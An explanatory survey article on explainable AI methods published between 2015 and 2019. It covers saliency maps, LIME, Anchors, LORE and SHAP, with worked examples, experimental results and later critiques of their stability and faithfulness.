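# Explainable AI methods published from 2015 to 2019

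## What it means to explain a model, and why research grew after 2015

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers published most of the field's standard techniques between 2015 and 2019. In *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers on the subject and ranked the computer-science works that computer scientists in the field cite most. The top five were LIME, SHAP, gradient saliency maps, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The saliency maps are from 2013, and the other four appeared in 2016 or 2017.

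Explainable AI methods address the problem of the black box, a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

### Classifiers and neural networks

A classifier is a function that takes a list of features describing a case and returns a label, or a score for each possible label. A bank's classifier, for example, might take an applicant's income, debts and payment record and return a score for the chance of repayment. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) writes the function as b: Xᵐ → Y, where m is the number of features and Y is the set of labels. A learning algorithm produces b from a training set of past cases with known answers, and the builders then measure b's accuracy on a test set held back from training.

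A linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and anyone can read the weights. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training relies on the gradient, the list of derivatives giving how much the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the output back through the layers. The same backward pass can also compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the input, which gives how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Many explanation methods start from this input gradient.

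Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in this period, slide small grids of weights called filters across the picture. Each filter's responses at all positions form a feature map. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network whose first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Zeiler and Fergus found that second-layer units responded to corners and edges, third-layer units to textures, and fifth-layer units to entire objects such as keyboards and dogs.

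The owner of a neural network can inspect every number in it, but there are too many to make sense of. According to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues in *Explaining Explanations* (2018), ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture. A printout of all those operations would be a complete explanation, but it would be useless because nobody could understand it. Gilpin and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by whether people can understand it and how completely it describes the system, and they expect that improving one will usually worsen the other.

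### Kinds of explanation

Surveys from this period sorted methods by three distinctions. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, 2019) also separates readable models from post-hoc explanations. A readable model is kept simple so that its own rules or curves serve as the explanation, while a post-hoc explanation is computed after training. The third distinction is between model-agnostic methods, which need only inputs and outputs and so work on any model, and model-specific methods, which use internals such as weights or gradients. Carvalho and colleagues note that most post-hoc methods are model-agnostic. Saliency maps for images are usually an exception because they need the network's gradients.

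Guidotti and colleagues grouped methods by which of four problems they solve, and a single loan decision can show how the problems differ. Suppose a bank's black-box model gives an applicant a score of 0.42, and the bank refuses everyone below 0.50.

Explaining the model means finding a readable model that approximates the black box across all its inputs, called a global surrogate. The bank might fit a small decision tree to the black box's answers and tell the applicant that the system generally refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of income and who have paid late at least twice. Guidotti and colleagues measure a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the black box, whether or not that answer is correct. A tree with 94% fidelity gives a different answer from the bank's model for six applicants in every hundred, so it cannot explain the model's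 decisions about them.

Explaining the outcome requires only a reason for this one refusal. The bank could report that the average applicant scores 0.60, that this applicant's debts lowered the score by 0.16 and late payments by 0.09, and that income raised it by 0.07. This list is an attribution, which assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to the score. It may be exactly right for this applicant but not explain the next applicant's score.

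Inspecting the model shows some aspect of its behaviour without producing a substitute model. For example, a curve could show that the average score holds steady until debts reach 35% of income and then falls steeply. An auditor would learn more from this curve than the applicant, who still would not know why their own application was rejected.

Designing a transparent model avoids the black box. A bank, for example, can score applicants with a short table of points that applicants can add up themselves. The model is its own explanation, so there is no need to measure fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model, but the bank has to find a simple model that predicts well enough.

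Gilpin and colleagues divide the field differently, into methods that explain how a network processes an input, methods that explain what information the network represents internally, and systems designed to produce explanations. The second category covers a kind of question that the loan example leaves out. An investigator might want to know whether the bank's network has reconstructed applicants' ethnicity from their addresses, which a list of reasons for a single refusal would not settle.

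*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) reviewed about 400 works and sorted post-hoc techniques into text explanations, visualisations, local explanations, examples, simplifications and feature relevance. These categories overlap, since a saliency map is visual, local and a measure of relevance. The paper's more useful contribution is to define explainability relative to an audience, since details that show a data scientist how a model works may not help a borrower understand it.

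### Methods before 2015

Most of these ideas had working versions before 2015. Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. An ordinary tree-learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because every split divides the training examples further. TREPAN generates new cases that satisfy the conditions leading to a branch and uses the network to label them, so it can consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. On four datasets, the extracted trees, limited to 15 internal nodes, agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. For heart disease, the extracted tree reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that the standard algorithm C4.5 learned directly from the data. Craven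 and Shavlik counted nodes and symbols as a substitute for measuring comprehensibility, so these results don't show whether people understood the trees.

TREPAN explains a model globally, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, sought attributions for single predictions of any classifier. Earlier general methods ignored one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the expression "1 OR 1" to show why that fails. Masking either value alone leaves the result at 1, so both values look irrelevant even though together they determine the result.

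Their remedy considers every combination of known and unknown features. If both values are unknown and all inputs are equally likely, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4. Learning either value raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each value therefore adds 1/4 when learned first and 0 when learned second, an average of 1/8 over the two orders. The two averages add up to the full gain of 1/4. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. The number of combinations doubles with every extra feature, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the values by sampling.

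For image networks, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network's score for a class is far from linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of w at each pixel, kept the largest value across the colour channels and drew the result as a heat map, called a saliency map. Computing it takes one backward pass. They used the maps as the starting point for a standard segmentation program and located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a large image-recognition contest, with an error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but they had trained their network only on image labels, without marked object positions. The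 approximation holds only near I₀, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cautioned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Zeiler and Fergus traced chosen activations back to the pixels with a "deconvolutional" network, which runs the layers in reverse. It puts each pooled value back where it came from, applies a ReLU and then applies the flipped filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to computing a gradient, except at the ReLU layers. Using the resulting pictures, Zeiler and Fergus found that the first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge captured little mid-frequency detail. They improved classification by shrinking the filters and moving them in smaller steps.

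Their other, simpler technique was to slide a grey square over the image and record the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face made that probability fall sharply, and if the ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". Occlusion is a perturbation, a deliberate change to an input to see how the output responds. Because this method hides one region at a time, it is subject to the "1 OR 1" problem. If either of two regions would be enough for the network's answer, covering each in turn may not show that either matters.

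### The growth in research

Carvalho and colleagues trace interest in explanation back to the expert systems of the 1970s and describe a later lull, when researchers put predictive power first. On 10 December 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for works mentioning "XAI", "explainable artificial intelligence" or "interpretable artificial intelligence". They charted the results from 2012 and concluded that interest had spread through the research community only from 2017. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) shows a similar pattern in the papers it includes, with five from 2014, three from 2015, a steady rise from 2016 and a marked jump in 2018. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) found the steepest growth after 2020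 and a peak in 2023 and 2024.

Part of the rise reflects a change in terminology. None of the four older works above uses any of the three Scopus phrases in its title or abstract, so the search would have missed them whatever their date. The growth in workshops and surveys suggests that research activity did increase, though the counts probably understate the earlier work.

The surveys give plausible reasons why research grew after 2015 but don't measure their relative importance. One is the success of deep learning. In the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a convolutional network achieved an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. From then on, the most accurate models in several fields were also among the hardest to interpret.

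Another reason research grew is that models were making or guiding decisions about people. Guidotti and colleagues cite an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people high-risk twice as often as white people. COMPAS was a black box because its owner kept it secret, so better methods for interpreting neural networks would not have opened it. Guidotti and colleagues also cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points among three American credit bureaus. Their oldest example is a computer program that a London medical school used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. It marked down women and ethnic minorities, whom it identified from surnames and birthplaces. This example complicates the argument,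 because Guidotti and colleagues themselves remark that automated discrimination does not need a black box.

Regulation and government funding also encouraged research. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from May 2018, contained clauses that some lawyers read as a right to explanation. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded work on explainable AI at 11 American laboratories.

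### Lipton's objection

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers were calling models interpretable without defining the word, and that they had different aims in mind. Some wanted to trust a model, but Lipton argued that if trust means confidence that the model predicts well, accuracy on test data already supplies it and interpretability adds nothing. Others hoped to find causes, although a model trained to predict learns associations. Some worried about whether a model would still work when conditions changed, as when borrowers improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits, which changes their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. Others wanted useful information for a human decision-maker, or assurance that decisions were fair. A method can serve one of these aims and fail another. For example, showing a doctor similar past cases may help with a diagnosis without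 revealing anything about how the model works.

Lipton found that "transparent" was also used loosely. It could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training algorithm behaves in ways mathematicians understand. Linear models, which many papers called interpretable by nature, reliably meet only the last definition. Nobody can step through a linear model with thousands of features in reasonable time, and linear models' weights can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or immune deficiency.

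The sharpest warning concerned post-hoc explanation, the category that includes most of the period's famous methods. Lipton cautioned that someone who tunes explanations until they satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but false ones. He compared this to university admissions, where officials have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised racial or gender discrimination. Gilpin and colleagues went further and called it unethical to win trust with a simplified description when users cannot understand its limits. Lipton still accepted post-hoc methods, which can yield useful information without reducing a model's accuracy, but he wanted each paper to state a specific objective and show evidence that its form of explanation meets it.

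## Simple models and rules fitted around one prediction: LIME and Anchors

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on altered copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work on any classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). The simple model is a surrogate, like TREPAN's decision trees, but it has to match the black box only near one input, which Ribeiro and colleagues considered far more feasible than matching it everywhere.

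### How LIME works

LIME first represents the input in terms a person can understand, whatever features the black box uses. A sentence becomes a list of its words, and a photograph becomes a set of superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each word or patch has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original input is all ones.

LIME then makes thousands of altered copies. For each copy it draws at random how many words or patches to keep, and then which ones. It deletes the remaining words, or paints the remaining patches grey, and runs the black box on the result. Copies that stay close to the original get more weight:

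π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original, z is a copy and D is a distance between them. The formula is called the kernel, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as this distance grows.

Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the black box's score for a copy, z′ is that copy's row of ones and zeros, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear surrogates with at most K non-zero weights. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. The K weights are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining one image prediction from Google's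 Inception network took about ten minutes.

Numbers in a table, such as a person's age, can't be present or absent, so LIME's software draws new values from a normal distribution around the case. By default, it also sorts each numeric feature's values into four bins and fits weights to the bins.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier scores how positive a phrase is, and we use LIME to explain why "not bad" scores 0.8. Each of the two words can be kept or removed, so there are only four versions to try. If D is the straight-line distance between the rows of ones and zeros that record which words are kept, and σ is about 1.2, each missing word halves a version's weight.

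| Words kept | Classifier's score | Weight | Fitted score | Fitted score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.575 |
| not | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| bad | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| neither | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.275 |

The weighted fit has an intercept of 0.1 and gives "not" a weight of 0.4 and "bad" a weight of 0.2. If all samples count equally, the weight of "not" falls to 0.25 and that of "bad" to 0.05, so a user would conclude that "bad" hardly matters. The two explanations describe the same classifier and differ only because the definition of "near" changed.

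Shrinking the neighbourhood further does not give a correct answer either. As σ approaches zero, the weights approach 0.7 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad", which are the drops in score from deleting each word on its own. A very narrow kernel therefore turns LIME into one-at-a-time removal and brings back the "1 OR 1" problem.

A linear fit also misses how the two words interact. Adding "bad" to "not" raises the score by 0.5, while adding "bad" to an empty phrase lowers it by 0.4, and a single weight can't capture both. The weighted fit gives the phrase itself a score of 0.7, compared with the classifier's 0.8. Its R², the share of the variation in the scores it accounts for, is only 0.53.

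Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear near the input, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. They also noted that the on/off representation limits what LIME can express. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of patches can show this.

### Choosing which predictions to show

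One explanation reveals little about a whole model, and reading thousands would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"), which selects a small, varied set of predictions for a person to inspect.

SP-LIME explains every case in a dataset and records the size of each feature's weight in each explanation. A feature's importance is the square root of the sum of those sizes across all cases, so features that help to explain many predictions score highly. SP-LIME then looks for the set of cases whose explanations cover the features with the highest total importance, counting each feature only once. If it has already picked a product review explained by "refund" and "broken", a second review explained by the same two words adds nothing.

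Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME adds one case at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most new importance. This procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Ribeiro and colleagues left images for future work because a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

### Experiments with LIME

To compare explanations with a known answer, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one product review. LIME recovered over 90% of the words these models used. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. The test favoured LIME in one respect, because LIME could also return ten words. It also didn't check whether LIME gave the words the right weights.

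In another experiment, people had to choose between two classifiers that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One had learned from the original posts, and the other from a cleaned version that left out many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere. The first classifier was more accurate on the newsgroup test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). It relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were about atheism.

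Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw six documents with up to six highlighted words for each classifier. They did best with LIME explanations chosen by SP-LIME. They also did well with the one-at-a-time method, so much of the benefit may come simply from seeing influential words rather than from LIME's regression. In a follow-up, workers marked words to delete from the worse classifier. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages.

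In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Every wolf in the 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might use. After seeing which patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

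This is good evidence that LIME can expose an obvious shortcut to people who know what to look for. But the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. It also didn't include a sound model, so it can't show whether LIME helps people distinguish sound models from flawed ones or just makes them more suspicious.

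### Anchors

A LIME explanation doesn't indicate which other inputs it applies to. Someone who sees a positive weight for "not" in "This movie is not bad" may expect "not" to help in "This movie is not very good", where it does the opposite. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the weights with an if-then rule. For the first sentence, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model almost always predicts "positive".

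An anchor is a rule A that is true of the original input x and keeps the model's prediction the same with high probability when everything else varies. Its precision is

prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0], for random inputs z that satisfy A

and its coverage is the probability that a random altered input satisfies A at all. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95 and preferred the rule with the widest coverage. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, had already proposed judging explanations by precision, coverage and the effort they demand of a person.

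The "not bad" table illustrates both measures. Suppose scores above 0.5 count as positive and the four versions are equally likely. The rule "contains 'not'" covers two versions, only one of which is positive, so its precision is 1/2. The same holds for "contains 'bad'". A rule requiring both words captures the interaction that LIME's two weights could not express, which raises precision to 1 but reduces coverage to 1/4.

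Anchors alters a sentence by replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech instead of deleting them, so the sentence stays coherent. For images, it keeps the patches named in the rule and covers the rest with another picture.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Estimating every candidate's precision accurately would take too many runs of the model, so the method repeatedly tests the candidate that looks best and the rival that could still turn out to be better. It stops when their estimated precisions are far enough apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step to avoid committing to a bad first condition, and accepts a rule only when the rule's precision exceeds the threshold with high confidence. The explanations in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) proposes reusing earlier rules to speed up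 the search.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors against LIME with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. After seeing explanations, the students predicted what a model would do on new cases or answered "I don't know". The models predicted income, predicted re-arrest after prison, or answered questions about a picture. The table gives results after the students had seen one explanation.

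| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, LIME | Correct, anchor | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchor | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Re-arrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| First picture | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

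The percentages of correct answers include only the questions that students chose to answer. With anchors, students were usually right and at least about twice as fast on most tasks, but they answered far fewer questions. On the income task, LIME users predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while anchor users predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. Anchors are therefore better when a confident mistake is worse than no answer. Their advantage in precision varied. After a second explanation, LIME users were correct on 89.9% of the income questions they answered, slightly above the 87.4% for anchor users, but on the re-arrest task LIME users fell to 72.9% while anchor users stayed at 95.8%.

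Anchors work poorly near a model's decision boundary, where almost any change reverses the prediction. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age, marital status and occupation. Hardly anyone else would meet all nine, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), which applied anchors to an astronomical classifier, reports the same weakness.

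*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, another rule-based method, which works on tabular data. LORE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, to generate similar cases on both sides of the decision boundary. It then fits a small decision tree to these cases. The tree provides the rule that applies to the original case and the smallest changes that would lead to the other outcome. In the paper's example, a bank's model refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old without a job or car. The rule is "age at most 25, no job, amount over 5,000", and one suggested change is to have a clerk's job and a car. Because the rules describe the tree rather than the bank's model, the model could still refuse an applicant who made that change.

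### Differences between runs

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. How much they differ depends on the data. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on individual documents and 50 times on individual criminal-justice records. The top features for the criminal-justice records hardly changed, but for some documents the selected words varied from run to run.

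Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much LIME's results varied between runs for a random forest that predicted income from 12 features. Over five runs with 5,000 copies each, the typical correlation between two feature rankings was 0.944, where 1 means identical order. The three most important features usually stayed the same. Kernel SHAP, a related method that estimates Shapley values by regression, reached 0.997, but the two methods used different amounts of computation. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1 over ten runs with fixed patches. These results suggest that a user can often rely on LIME's top few features, but should repeat the run before interpreting small differences in weight.

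Stable explanations may still fit poorly. In Patel's experiment, the median R² was 0.545, close to the value in the "not bad" example, and about a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. Turning on LIME's default bins raised the median to about 0.62.

### Kernel width and sampling

Additional copies reduce random variation but can't correct a badly chosen neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues showed this with artificial data. A decision tree split the data into six regions using three features, and a different set of features determined the answer within each region. In several regions, LIME mostly returned the features that separated the regions, not the ones that mattered locally. When they sampled from a range one-tenth as wide in one of these regions, LIME found the correct local features. The random forest being explained had evidently learned these features, but the default sampling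 range was too wide for LIME to detect them.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) notes that LIME's default kernel width for tabular data is ¾√n, where n is the number of features. This width does not depend on how sharply the model's output curves near the case being explained. *Regional Explanations* (2026) argues that the width is especially hard to tune when there are many features.

LIME's usual sampling also ignores relationships between features. It may pair an age of 20 with 30 years of work experience, and the model's predictions for these impossible cases then influence the explanation. Salih (2024), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods SHAP and LIME*, found that correlated features and the choice of model strongly affect the results of both methods.

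### Segmentation of images

For images, the choice of patches can matter more than the random sampling. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) explained a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms, changing only the method for dividing the page. The correlation between repeated runs was 0.432 with Quickshift, a common superpixel algorithm, 0.792 with SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, 0.933 with boxes drawn around each piece of text, and 0.975 with a plain grid of 16 squares.

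Part of the reason is that fewer patches mean fewer weights to estimate. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, stability fell below SLIC's. The choice of patches also determined what LIME could show. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and networks learn to use the codes instead of the content. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 sampled documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. An auditor using SLIC would probably have missed the networks' reliance on the codes. The comparison favours text boxes somewhat, because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the text-box result.

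### Attempts to repair LIME

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list nearly 50 variants of LIME, about 20 of which aim to make it more stable. They change different parts of the procedure:

- S-LIME estimates how many altered copies it needs for a stable result.
- BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which can combine the samples with prior knowledge about the features.
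- DLIME replaces random copies with real cases from a cluster of similar training data, so every run gives the same answer.
- OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit.
- GLIME draws its samples close to the input in the first place, instead of sampling widely and giving distant copies little weight. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) explains that when those weights become very small, LIME's complexity penalty can dominate the fit.
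- DSEG-LIME divides images with a large pretrained segmentation model. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, report that its patches match concepts people recognise better than standard ones do.

Each of these fixes has a drawback. DLIME needs training data, which an outside auditor may not have, and its explanations can be wrong even though they are the same on every run. A strong prior in BayLIME makes runs agree partly by reducing the influence of the model's own behaviour on the explanation. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reduces the error by fitting a non-linear surrogate, which is harder to interpret than a short list of weights.

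LIME's charts can also display an explanation incorrectly when its numbers are sound. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, found that the default charts scrambled words in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian.

There is little basis for ranking LIME's variants, because many papers compared a new variant only with the original, and Knab and colleagues found no available code for half of the methods in their survey.

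## Sharing out a prediction with Shapley values: SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a prediction by dividing it among the input features. It starts from the model's output when no features are known, and gives each feature a share of the difference between that output and the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the shares on the Shapley value, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko had done in 2010. They also proved that no other method of the same form has all of a certain set of desirable properties, and introduced faster ways to estimate the values.

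### The Shapley value

As in the "1 OR 1" example, a player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on arrival, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. If v(S) is the payoff for a group S of players, the value for player i among M players is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include i. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i. To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as players and the model's output when only the features in S are known as v(S).

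Lundberg and Lee illustrated this with a sickness score. The score is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with exactly one of them, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, there are two orders to consider:

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each symptom gets half of 5 plus half of −3, which is 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2.

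Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide this score between the symptoms. They also asked 52 people to divide $5 among three men whose joint pay depended on their best quiz score. The men had 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, so the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The second man gets $2 because he adds $4 if he comes before the first man and nothing if he comes after. In both cases, Lundberg and Lee found that the most common answer was much closer to SHAP's than to those of LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks.

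This suggests that Shapley values match a common idea of fair credit, at least in two small puzzles. It doesn't show that people can use them to understand a model. In the sickness example, curing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, but a reader could easily take fever's value of 1 to mean that curing it would lower the score.

### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of the form

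g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. They named these additive feature attribution methods. One of the six was Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick had introduced in 2016 and which already estimated Shapley values by sampling.

Lundberg and Lee wanted an additive explanation to have three properties:

- Local accuracy means that φ₀ and the attributions add up to the model's output for the input.
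- Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency concerns a change of model. If a feature adds at least as much to the new model's output as to the old one's, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

They built on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young to prove that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME generally lacks local accuracy. In the "not bad" example, the LIME fit with equal weights gave the phrase 0.575 instead of the classifier's 0.8. The Shapley values are the same as that fit's word weights, 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", but they are added to 0.5, the classifier's score for an empty phrase, so the total is exactly 0.8.

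The theorem assumes that an explanation should be a sum with one number per feature. Such a sum can't express interactions, so the Shapley value divides them among the features. The 0.05 for "bad" averages a fall when the word appears alone and a rise when it follows "not", but the user sees only the average. The theorem also takes v as given, so it doesn't determine what a model's output should be when a feature is missing. Each way of defining that output leads to its own Shapley values, which are unique only for that definition.

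### Kernel SHAP

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every group of features, and thirty features have more than a billion groups. Kernel SHAP, the version of the method that works on any model, therefore estimates the values from a sample of groups. It uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME but drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's kernel with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

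where |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many features from M. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression over all the groups returns the Shapley values.

With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. If a copy keeps all the features or none, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must be exact for those two copies. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetrical, so a nearly empty copy counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME's weights fall as more features are removed.

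In the "not bad" example, the infinite weights fix φ₀ at 0.5 and require the two words' values to add up to 0.3. The other two copies, "not" and "bad", have equal weights, and the best fit under this constraint gives "not" a value of 0.25 and "bad" a value of 0.05. This fit is exact for the full phrase, but it predicts 0.75 for "not" alone and 0.55 for "bad" alone, compared with true scores of 0.3 and 0.1. SHAP values can therefore be a poor guide to what the model would do if a feature were removed.

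Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach a given accuracy. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several estimators on three datasets. For the datasets with 10 and 79 features, a variant of Kernel SHAP converged fastest. This variant pairs each sampled group of features with the group of all the features left out. For the dataset with 280 features, a version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method was among the fastest, probably because it takes fewer samples for features that hardly matter.

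### Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

Many models for tabular data add up or average the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. In 2018 and 2019, Lundberg and other colleagues developed Tree SHAP for these models. It doesn't need to sample groups at random.

Tree SHAP is fast because each leaf of a tree depends on only a few features. Whether a case reaches a leaf depends on the tests along the path from the root, so a leaf six levels down involves at most six features, however many the model has. Each leaf can therefore be treated as a small game with only those features as players. The algorithm computes their shares as it moves through the tree, storing intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations. It can then add each feature's shares across leaves and trees, because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values.

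Tree SHAP has two versions. When the tree tests a missing feature, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. For a tree with L leaves and depth H, its running time grows in proportion to LH². With 64 leaves and a depth of 6, LH² is 2,304, whereas 50 features can form about 10¹⁵ groups. The interventional version fills in missing features from a set of background cases, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree and the number of those cases. Both versions run in polynomial time instead of the exponential time needed to check every group of features.

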